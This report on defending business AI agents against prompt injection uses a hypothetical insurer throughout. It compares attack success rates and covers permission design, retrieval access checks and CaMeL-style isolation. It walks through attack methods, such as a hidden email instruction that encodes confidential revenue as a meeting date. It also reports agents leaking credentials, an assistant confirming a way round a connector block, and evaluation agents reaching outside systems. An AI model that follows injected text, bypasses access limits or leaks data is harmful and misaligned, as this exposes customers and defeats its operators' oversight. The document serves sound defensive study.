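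An attack that fails once may work on a second try, because a model's output varies from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### Who the attacker is

Testing a new model with old attacks can make the model look safer than it is. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute tested an agent against known attacks, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks against the same agent, and the success rate rose to 81%.

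Automation has since made strong attacks easier to mount. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections and tested it on a copy of the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A rate measured with human volunteers could therefore badly understate what an attacker with a good automated tool would achieve.

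OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training to teach new models to resist the attacks it finds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, both cheaper models. Astra then reduced the rate to 0.21%.

That is a large improvement, but it was measured against GPT-Red, whose methods helped to train the model. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time when allowed fifteen attempts. Fifteen attempts can at most multiply the single-attempt rate by fifteen, so the rate per attempt was at least 0.57%, more than double the rate for GPT-Red. Astra also improved a great deal against Gray Swan's attacks, so it evidently learned to resist injections in general, though it learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks best.

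How a tester builds the scenario can matter just as much. OpenAI also gave its models a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board full of posts urging them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, followed the posts' instructions in 52% of samples in this unfamiliar setting, while Astra followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to draw out this behaviour, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

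### Code, browsers, desktops and connectors

Injection success rates for the same model can vary widely between environments. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, with no safeguards in place. When the model worked through a graphical desktop and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

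Success rates varied less between types of agent in the public competition. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called business and household tools, 3.13% against those that operated a screen and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they based on transcripts of real work, may have resembled the models' safety training. Attacks on Opus 4.5, however, succeeded most often when it operated a screen.

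The insurer's coding agent may not be its safest agent, despite these test results. The GitHub attacks described earlier all succeeded against coding agents, under conditions that a test in a restricted environment would not have included.

Results can also differ between two kinds of connection to business software. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's connector test and 0.910 on its test of function calls (another name for tool calls). OpenAI has since retired both tests because its recent models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. A perfect score on the connector test also doesn't prove that a model is safe, since Gray Swan's attackers still broke Sol in at least a fifth of cases within 15 attempts.

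Models can rank differently in browser tests than in mixed tests. In Anthropic's browser test without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On Gray Swan's mixed set, Opus 5 did better, with about a third of Sonnet 5's rate. A company that picks a model for a browsing agent from the mixed-set ranking could pick the wrong one.

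Such comparisons are difficult because vendors report different tests. In a comparison of safety documents from the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results from Gray Swan's tests, an automated attack tool and 129 browser environments, while OpenAI relied on an internal connector test. Meta, which publishes its models for others to run, had no equivalent report for a closed model. OpenAI has since narrowed this gap by using Gray Swan's attacks to test Astra.

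### With safeguards switched on

In the same browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios when a setting called auto mode was on. Auto mode adds two checks to the model's own resistance to attacks. One looks for injected instructions in what the model reads, and the other reviews risky actions before they run.

No injection succeeded in the 129 scenarios tested with the safeguards, so the true success rate lies between zero and 2.3%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 2.3%, a random sample of 129 scenarios would still contain no successes one time in twenty. The safeguards almost certainly had some effect, because at the unprotected rate of 3.7% the chance of no successes in 129 scenarios is below 1%.

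But the 2.3% limit holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will face. They aren't, because Anthropic chose them, and a real attacker will look for a situation that Anthropic did not think of. The limit also applies only to the attacks and safeguards tested. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past systems whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero.

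Safeguards have also performed much worse than this. For Opus 4.6 on the desktop, they reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have included very few scenarios.

### Why Cisco's higher figures measure something else

In 2026 the network company Cisco published much more alarming numbers for what it called prompt injection. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations. Attackers succeeded in the multi-turn conversations between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

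The attacker in Cisco's study is the user. The techniques include role-play and splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, and the unwanted outputs include hate speech and specialised advice, so the study mostly covers jailbreaking rather than indirect injection. Cisco also tested the models without connecting them to business systems. An insurer therefore can't use the figures to estimate how often a policyholder's email would redirect its support agent.

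The study is still useful for showing that tests with single prompts can miss what a persistent attacker achieves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single prompts and 24.7% in conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. But conversations did not always help the attacker. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, 64.9% of single prompts succeeded, compared with only 30.9% of conversations.

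Most injection tests do not cover attacks that develop over several messages. In the public competition, the injected text had one turn to succeed, so participants could not build on the agent's reply within the same conversation. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't either. But the insurer's support agent answers mail, so a policyholder can read its reply and write again. A single-turn success rate may not apply to that exchange.

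### From a test rate to a company's risk

The number of hijackings depends on how many attacks reach a company's agents as well as on the success rate. If 100 emails a year contain an injection as good as those in Gray Swan's set, and each succeeds 0.2% of the time, the insurer should expect about one hijacking every five years. At 20,000 such emails a year, which an automated attacker could easily send, it should expect about 40 a year. That figure would be lower if the emails were all alike, because copies of a failed attack tend to fail too.

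Success rates from tests may be too high for this calculation. Participants in the public competition could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly what the agent had to do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. The bound is looser for the insurer's ticket system, whose inner workings outsiders can't see, than for an agent whose configuration is public.

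Microsoft saw injection attempts in public repositories, so people are trying such attacks outside the laboratory. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, told reporters that attackers were becoming more sophisticated and had begun to use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions.

Such sightings can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts went unseen. They also probably leave out the attacks that matter most. People notice and report a clumsy injection because it leaves odd text in a log or reply, but the competition showed that agents can carry out a harmful action and then give the user an ordinary answer. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for injection than it would be for laptop theft.

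### Is the problem nearly solved?

Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A headline in The Decoder in the summer of 2026 went further and suggested that Opus 5 may have solved injection in browsers.

Cherny's claim is well supported. Within eight months, Anthropic's best injection success rate on Gray Swan's tests fell from 33.6% in ten attempts to 2.0% in fifteen. The test changed in between, but the drop is too large for that to explain it. Google and OpenAI have also improved greatly. The remaining risk may already be small enough to accept for an agent that can only summarise public web pages.

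No number of failed attacks can show that prompt injection is solved, because each failure concerns one text in one setting and an attacker needs only one text that works. Language models still have no equivalent of the parameterised query. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The objection is weaker than it may seem, because companies routinely accept imperfect protection. Banks issue payment cards even though criminals will misuse some of them, because they know the fraud rate fairly well and can cap or reverse a loss. The insurer has neither advantage yet, because attackers can change their methods faster than anyone can update a benchmark, and a claim payment sent to a stranger's account may be gone by the next morning.

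Attempts also cost attackers almost nothing. If the burst-pipe claim is worth $8,000 and an attacker has a 2% chance of redirecting it within fifteen emails, those emails earn $160 on average. A better model that cut the chance to 0.2% would reduce that to $16, which is still a profit. Requiring an employee to phone the customer before any agent sends money to a new account would reduce it much further, whichever model the insurer uses.

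## Whose permissions an agent uses

An agent that is hijacked or makes a mistake can do only what its accounts allow. Business systems normally check each request in two ways. Authentication establishes who is making the request, for example from a password or a digital key. Authorisation decides whether that person or program is allowed to do what is requested. Agents complicate both checks because the account making a request may not show where it started. A request that the records agent sends to the insurer's customer database may have started with an employee, another agent or a policyholder's email, but the database can usually identify only the account that the agent logged in with.

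Under least privilege, that account would have only the permissions its task needs. This is easy to arrange for a payroll program, which does the same thing every month. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so whoever sets up the account has to guess which permissions it will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

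### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The confused deputy, used earlier to describe language models, was originally a permissions problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in its own directory, which contained Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights instead and let the output overwrite the billing records.

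Every component worked as its programmers intended, but the compiler acted for two parties, Tymshare and the customer, and used Tymshare's permission to carry out the customer's request. University of Washington lecture notes headed *capcisum* give several possible repairs. The compiler could switch to the customer's identity before opening a file the customer has named, or it could check each name against the customer's permissions. A third repair replaces the file name with a capability, a reference that carries the permission to use the file, so customers can pass on only the capabilities they have.

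The insurer's records agent has the same problem as Hardy's compiler whenever someone supplies a claim number. The agent is allowed to open every claim, so if the database checks only the agent's account, a policyholder who types a neighbour's number can receive the neighbour's claim, even without an injection. An injection makes the problem worse, because a hijacked agent can misuse any right it has, whereas Hardy's compiler could misuse its rights in only one particular way.

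### The user's rights or the agent's own account

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent log in as the person who uses it. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as common, both where people give agents their passwords and where an agent runs on an employee's computer under that employee's account. Its one real advantage is that the company has already decided what each employee may see, so a call-centre trainee's agent could not open a medical report that is off limits to the trainee.

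Running an agent under a user's login is risky when the user has more access than the agent needs. If a claims manager asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, one message may contain injected instructions. The agent only needs to read the mailbox, but under the manager's login it can also open medical reports and approve payments. The logs will attribute the agent's actions to the manager. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins because of both the excess access and the misattributed actions.

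Giving the agent its own account fixes the logs but can expose documents to employees who aren't allowed to read them. An account that serves the whole company needs access to every document that any employee is allowed to read. Unless other software checks who is asking, each employee can then get all of them through the agent. That is how the trainee in the earlier example got the medical report.

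Agent accounts are also easy to forget. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists accounts that outlive their agents and unused credentials that an attacker could pick up. It also describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities but its authorisation stays the same. At the insurer, an engineer might give the support agent broad access to the claims archive when it can only draft text, and a later update might let it send email.

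Thakker recommends combining the two. The agent always has its own identity, and when it works for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the log shows both. A request can succeed only if both the agent and the user have permission for it. The manager's email agent could then read the manager's mail and do nothing else, because that is all the agent is permitted to do. The trainee would get no medical reports from the records agent, because trainees don't have access to them.

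Some agents don't work for one particular employee, so they run under their own identity. Thakker's example is an agent that sorts support tickets. It can read the queue, but it can change only a ticket's labels and where the ticket goes.

The insurer's support agent falls between these cases. No employee launches it, but each ticket concerns one policyholder, so the insurer could treat the policyholder as the user and let the agent open only that customer's records while it works on the ticket. This would prevent the trick with the neighbour's claim number, but it would also make authentication more important. A web form behind a login gives good evidence of who is writing, while an email's sender address gives much less because senders can forge it. Even with perfect authentication, an injection could misuse whatever remains in *A* ∩ *U*.

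### Two leaks without an attacker

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported two cases that NordLayer, a network-security company, had found with its monitoring tool. In the first, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's written instructions told the assistant to get an access token from a configuration file, which also held production passwords, a token for the human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

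The assistant later opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It then retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that running programs can read), which exposed more passwords. In one session it wrote that the credentials had leaked and should be replaced.

NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says this kind of repetition happens because agents don't retain rules between sessions. That is probably part of the explanation, but the project's instructions did carry over, and the assistant returned to the same file by following them. Moving the one necessary token to a separate file would have prevented most of the exposure, even if the assistant remembered nothing.

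A stronger fix is a credential proxy, software that adds the password or token to an outgoing request so that the agent never sees it. But Thakker warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy. A hijacked agent can still use the password or token without seeing it, so the proxy needs its own rules about which agent may contact which system.

The second case involved Confluence, software in which companies keep internal documentation. The company's official connector blocked an AI assistant from reading certain pages. An employee asked whether creating an API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The employee could probably already open those pages. If so, the company had restricted the agent's rights (*A*), and the token gave the agent all the employee's rights (*U*) instead of only those the two shared (*A* ∩ *U*).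 In Confluence, this would have looked like an employee reading pages they were allowed to read.

NordLayer sells products for this kind of problem, and two cases are weak evidence of how common it is. The cases show that an account's limits restrict an agent only if it can't reach another credential. In a more serious example from Kantara's John Fiske, OpenAI agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents shared access information with one another and got into systems outside the evaluation.

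### What NIST has settled so far

The February concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agents.

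The principles are largely consistent with Thakker's. Each agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people it works for, and the company should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Software outside the model should decide what the agent may do and keep a record that the agent can't alter. NIST says that preventing a confused deputy takes several of these measures together, including least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement.

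NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide with worked examples. The concept paper also excluded retrieval from the project's scope, although many company documents reach agents through retrieval.

### Checking before the model reads

A search engine ranks documents by how well they match a question, and a confidential document may match best of all. Francisco Javier Arceo and Varsha Prasad Narsing of Red Hat, a software company, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for secure retrieval as two tests that a document *d* must pass for a query *q* from a user *u*:

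relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

Here θ is the minimum match score and *P* is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval applies only the first test.

One design checks users' permissions in stages. When software loads a document into the search index, it attaches the owner's details to every passage. When a user asks a question, the system first checks whether that user may search the collection. It then discards any passage the user may not read and adds only the remaining passages to the model's context. One model can serve every department because it receives only what the current user may see.

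Filtering the finished answer is too late to enforce permissions. A filter that checks only the answer's words can't reliably tell which document they came from. It might catch a policy number copied from a medical report, but if a trainee asks whether a claimant has a bad back, the answer "yes" discloses the diagnosis. An agent may also call several tools before it writes its answer, so the data could already have left in a web request or an email. Arceo and Narsing therefore assume that the model may leak anything it receives, and they check permissions before data enters its context.

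They tested the design with 300 synthetic documents divided equally among a finance, an engineering and a legal department. Each setup faced 300 probes in which a user from one department asked for another's documents, and 90 more that added prompt injections. They also varied where the agent's loop ran, on a server or in the user's own program. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the ordinary probes returned at least one forbidden passage. With the check, none did. The injection probes gave similar results:

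| Agent's loop runs in | Permission check | Injection probes that leaked | Mean response time for permitted queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's program | No | 72 of 90 | 4.2 s |
| User's program | Yes | 0 of 90 | 3.9 s |
| Server | No | 56 of 90 | 7.6 s |
| Server | Yes | 0 of 90 | 6.9 s |

The attacker's wording makes no difference here, unlike in tests of a model's own resistance, because ordinary software compares the user's attributes with the document's labels. The high leak rates without the check are not very surprising, since a search that ignores permissions doesn't filter out restricted documents. The experiment mainly confirms that the software enforces its rules correctly in a simple case where each document belongs to one department, whereas access lists in a real company overlap far more.

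The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the model took 3 to 7 seconds to respond through an outside service. The lower times with the check in the table reflect variation in that service. Running the loop on the server added about 3 seconds, but Arceo and Narsing still recommend it because someone who controls the user's program could skip a check that runs in that program.

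Some databases can limit a search to permitted documents. Others find the best matches in the whole collection and then remove the forbidden ones. The second method is equally safe, but it may leave nothing to read, because other departments' documents fill the list of matches. With 100 passages in the collection, this method found all the relevant permitted ones. With 1,000 it found a tenth of them, and with 50,000 only 0.2%. An insurer that tested it on a small archive would not see the problem until it loaded the full one.

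Data can also enter an agent's context by routes other than retrieval. Tools often run with the agent's credentials, so a tool that opens a claim by its number can bypass the document search and its permission check. Earlier turns of a conversation can contain material that the user has since lost the right to see. Arceo and Narsing's design addresses both problems by passing the user's authorisation to each tool and checking permissions on every turn, but their leak figures cover only retrieval.

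### A rule for everyone who sees the output

An agent's output often goes to someone other than the person who asked for it. An insurance adjuster is allowed to read the whole claim file, so a check of only the adjuster's permissions would let the agent load the whole file into its context when drafting an email to the policyholder.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose a stricter rule. A document may enter the context only if every participant may read it, and the participants include everyone who will receive the output. If *D*(*p*) is the set of documents that person *p* may read, the permitted context for participants *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

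*D*(*p*₁) ∩ *D*(*p*₂) ∩ … ∩ *D*(*p*ₙ).

Suppose the burst-pipe claim involves five documents with these readers:

| Document | Adjuster | Policyholder | Plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guide to water damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surveyor's report on the kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal claims handbook | Yes | No | No |
| Sum set aside for the claim | Yes | No | No |

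When the adjuster asks for a private summary, the agent may use all five. For an email to the policyholder, it may use only the first three. If the adjuster copies in the plumber, the agent may no longer use the policy, which leaves two. Adding a participant can therefore reduce what the agent may use but never expand it. A shared agent account has the opposite effect, because everyone's access can only grow as users are added.

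Bhatt and colleagues extend the rule to fine-tuning data and to shared documents, where everyone with permission to read the text counts as a participant.

### A revenue figure disguised as a date

The paper's main example shows why the recipient's permissions matter. Alice uses an assistant that can search her mailbox and draft replies. Bob, who can email her but can't read any of her data, wants to know the revenue of a confidential project.

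Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and asks her to name a day. The email also contains an instruction, which the model can read but Alice can't see, to look up the project's revenue in millions and propose the day of the month with that number. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's email, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and drafts a friendly reply proposing 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, which reveals the figure to Bob.

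Alice would miss the leak even if she read every word of the draft, because nothing in it looks confidential. She would have to know about the hidden instruction to see why the date mattered. A filter that looks for revenue figures would miss the leak for the same reason. If the assistant sends replies without review, Bob gets the same answer sooner.

A day of the month can take at most 31 values, so one reply can carry about five bits of information (log₂ 31 ≈ 4.95). That is enough to reveal a small round number but not the text of a contract. Bob could ask about another figure next week, however, and a longer reply could hide much more. Bhatt and colleagues describe the attack but do not measure how often it succeeds. The success rates reported earlier suggest that a recent model would follow such an instruction less often than the models of 2025.

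Under the all-participants rule, the attack fails whatever the model does. Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue document, so the software leaves it out of the context, and the model can't encode a number it hasn't received. As an exception, if Alice reviews her drafts, the software can ask for her explicit consent to use the document.

### Is access control the only defence that suffices?

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that only deterministic access control can reliably prevent such leaks. A deterministic check always gives the same decision for the same person and document, and no text in the document can change that decision.

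They first observe that an attacker's request may be identical to a legitimate one. If Alice's manager emailed to ask for the project's revenue, the assistant should find it. The difference is who is asking, and a classifier given only the text cannot determine that. This part of the argument is sound, and it holds however good the classifier becomes.

Bhatt and colleagues then argue that the existing alternatives work only some of the time. That is true of programs that look for injections in incoming text, and the disguised date shows that it is also true of output filters. It is less clear for systems that restrict the agent's steps. The paper considers one such system, CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The email attack still works under this restriction, because Alice asked the agent to search the mailbox and draft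 a reply. CaMeL also enforces policies on where data may go, but Bhatt and colleagues say that hidden encoding can defeat them. They seem to dismiss these policies too quickly, because software that tracks data after the agent reads it could refuse to send Bob any text produced from the revenue document, however innocent the text looks. Such a system would still need to know what Bob may read, so access control remains necessary, but the check could happen when the agent sends the text.

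The paper's guarantee also depends on the software correctly identifying the participants. This is easy in the email example, because Bob's address is in the recipient field. In EchoLeak, the only visible recipient was the employee who had asked the question, and the data left through an image URL. A check on the employee's rights would have allowed access to every document involved. The insurer could have blocked EchoLeak by counting the sender of each retrieved email as a participant, but then the assistant could never use a stranger's email and an internal document together, which most claims work requires.

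Finally, whether a defence suffices depends on what it protects. One that fails once in a thousand attempts may be good enough for the canteen menu. It probably isn't for medical reports, because the insurer can reverse some mistaken payments but can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis. The argument for a deterministic check is therefore strongest where the information is sensitive and outsiders can try repeatedly.

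### Wrong lists and missing handbooks

Even a perfect permission check will give people the wrong access if the access lists are wrong, and they often are. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a 2024 report that Copilot customers had found it could show them human-resources documents and chief executives' emails. A list that grants too much access may do little harm for years because nobody knows the exposed files exist. With retrieval, an employee who asks about salaries will get the best match from all the folders they are allowed to open, including those opened to them by mistake. The insurer should therefore review its lists before it connects an agent, starting with the folders that everyone can read.

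Permissions also change. Arceo and Narsing assume that the ownership label a document gets when it enters the index is correct and permanent. If the insurer later moves a claim file into a fraud investigation, the old label would keep the file available to people who should no longer see it. Any copy of the permissions in the index has to be updated when they change in the original system.

Even if every list were correct, an agent could combine permitted sources into an answer more sensitive than any of them. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of such an answer. For example, a trainee at the insurer might have permission to read injury statistics by street and a list of open claims by address. Neither document names an injured person, but an agent could identify one by combining them. Checking each document separately would miss this risk.

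The burst-pipe reply shows most clearly how the rule deprives an agent of useful context. The support agent needs the claims handbook to answer the policyholder correctly, but the policyholder isn't entitled to read the handbook, so the rule, applied strictly, removes it. The rule would also remove the claim record, unless the insurer has marked the decision as something the customer may know. The insurer would have to prepare material the agent could use, such as a version of the water-damage rules written for customers and a view of the claims database that shows only the customer's own claim status. That is a fair amount of work, though a careful company would want much of it done before an agent wrote to customers anyway.

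A permission check doesn't always make answers worse. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, removing other departments' passages raised the share of relevant results among the top five from 20% to 43%. But those passages were irrelevant as well as forbidden. The forbidden handbook is useful, so withholding it would make answers worse even if the search improved.

Asking the user for consent is one way around the problem. It would work well in the email example, because Alice would probably be suspicious of a message asking whether to use the project's revenue in a reply to Bob about a meeting. But NIST warns in its August post of consent fatigue, in which frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading. An adjuster who has to approve the handbook for each of sixty replies a day will stop looking at what else is on the list. Consent is more useful if the insurer clears routine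 documents in advance and asks only about the unusual ones.

None of this protects against harmful actions. The all-participants rule limits only what the model reads, so it would not stop a hijacked records agent from changing the bank details on the burst-pipe claim. For agents that manage computer infrastructure, Thakker suggests separating the right to propose a change from the right to apply it. At the insurer, the records agent could prepare the new bank details under its own account. After an employee had checked with the customer, a different account that the agent can't use would enter them.

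## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even with correct permissions, the insurer's agents have to read strangers' messages and act on some of them, so an injection will probably succeed eventually. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5's browser agent 1.4% of the time with safeguards on, and wrote that even 1% was a "meaningful risk". Software that scans incoming text for injections doesn't remove that risk, because adaptive attackers have beaten many published filters (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AutoDojo*).

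The remaining defence is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Microsoft suggests assuming that an attacker, or a mistake by the model, could make the agent do anything it can do for its user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this into the design principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

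### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The third is the easiest to overlook, because even an agent that can only load an image or show the user a link may be able to send data out.

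Vendors have usually fixed reported cases by blocking the specific route the researchers used to get data out. That doesn't protect a company that combines connectors from several sources, because the combination may include a route that no single vendor controls. One GitHub connector had the whole trifecta by itself, since it could read public issues, open private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request.

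The insurer's support agent has all three capabilities too. It reads whatever people type into the web form, it can get customers' records through the records agent, and its job is to write to outsiders.

The trifecta describes only theft, and an attacker who redirects a claim payment doesn't need to take any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. It allows an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

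- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something in a system or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

The insurer can't remove A from the support agent, because the agent's job is to read messages from the public. Without B, the agent could explain the published rules on water damage but couldn't tell the policyholder anything about her claim. Without C, it could write drafts for an employee to send. Meta would also let an agent send messages by itself to trusted recipients. This works for an assistant that reads spam, but at the insurer the person who writes the injection may also get the reply.

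The insurer could instead limit the agent to the records of the policyholder whose ticket is open, as the previous section suggested. An injection in her ticket could then extract only her own data. The Rule of Two would still require supervision, because it depends on how many of the properties an agent has, regardless of how much harm each one allows.

The internal coding agent in Meta's example can access sensitive systems (B) and change them (C). It stays within the rule by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. The insurer's coding agent would also comply if the orchestrator didn't copy the policyholder's untrusted message into the repair job.

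Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The rule is also coarse, since it restricts a whole session even if only one step uses untrusted text.

### Labels that travel with the data

With information-flow control, software decides separately whether to allow each action. It labels every piece of data, keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data, and checks them before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this older security method to agents at Microsoft. One label shows whether the data's source is trusted, and another shows who may read the data.

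When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both pieces:

*R*(combined) = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂

In the burst-pipe claim, a summary of the surveyor's report and the insurance policy may go to the adjuster and the policyholder but not to the plumber, who may read only the report. If the summary also draws on the policyholder's email, it becomes untrusted as well.

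Costa and colleagues describe two main checks. The first lets an agent take an action with real consequences only if both its decision and the inputs it uses come from trusted sources, which would stop a hijacked payment. The second lets a message go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents, which would stop a leak even if the agent were already following an attacker's instructions.

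Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so the software has to treat the output as influenced by all of them. Once an ordinary agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect of these checks using AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office suite, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them. To get useful work from an agent under such checks, developers have to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

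### CaMeL on one request

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) added labels and called the system CaMeL. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose an adjuster at the insurer asks CaMeL to send the surveyor's report to the plumber, whose address is in the policyholder's last email.

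1. The planner, which is a language model, receives the adjuster's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the plumber's address, fetches the report and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from an outsider. The planner never sees the email.
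3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It cannot call tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it as untrusted, because it came from the email.
5. The interpreter fetches the report along with its list of permitted readers.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the insurer's policy. If the address belongs to a known contact who may read the report, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the adjuster to approve it.

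If an injection in the email asks for medical files, it fails because no line of the program fetches them. An injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the plumber's. The DeepMind paper pointed out that Willison's original design had no defence against this. In CaMeL, the label on the address makes the interpreter stop and check.

The division also helps with privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so it can be a small model running on the insurer's own computers. The planner's vendor would then receive the adjuster's request but none of the policyholder's email.

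Setting up CaMeL requires documenting the exact format that every tool returns, because the planner writes the code that handles each tool's results before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, describes this as a modest job done once for each set of tools. Writing and updating the policies is a larger, continuing burden, as the DeepMind paper acknowledges.

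### What the protection costs in lost tasks

The DeepMind paper says that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but later tests show that it can fail many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

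In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. Some runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
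| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped about 99% of the attacks by itself. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the program for the task never used the tool that the attacker needed. The policy checks stopped the remaining attacks, but they also kept CaMeL from completing nearly half of the tasks it could complete without them.

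A company deciding from these figures whether to use the checks would probably underestimate their benefit, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts that were not written with CaMeL's design in mind. An attacker who knew the design would try to change a value such as the plumber's address, which only the checks protect.

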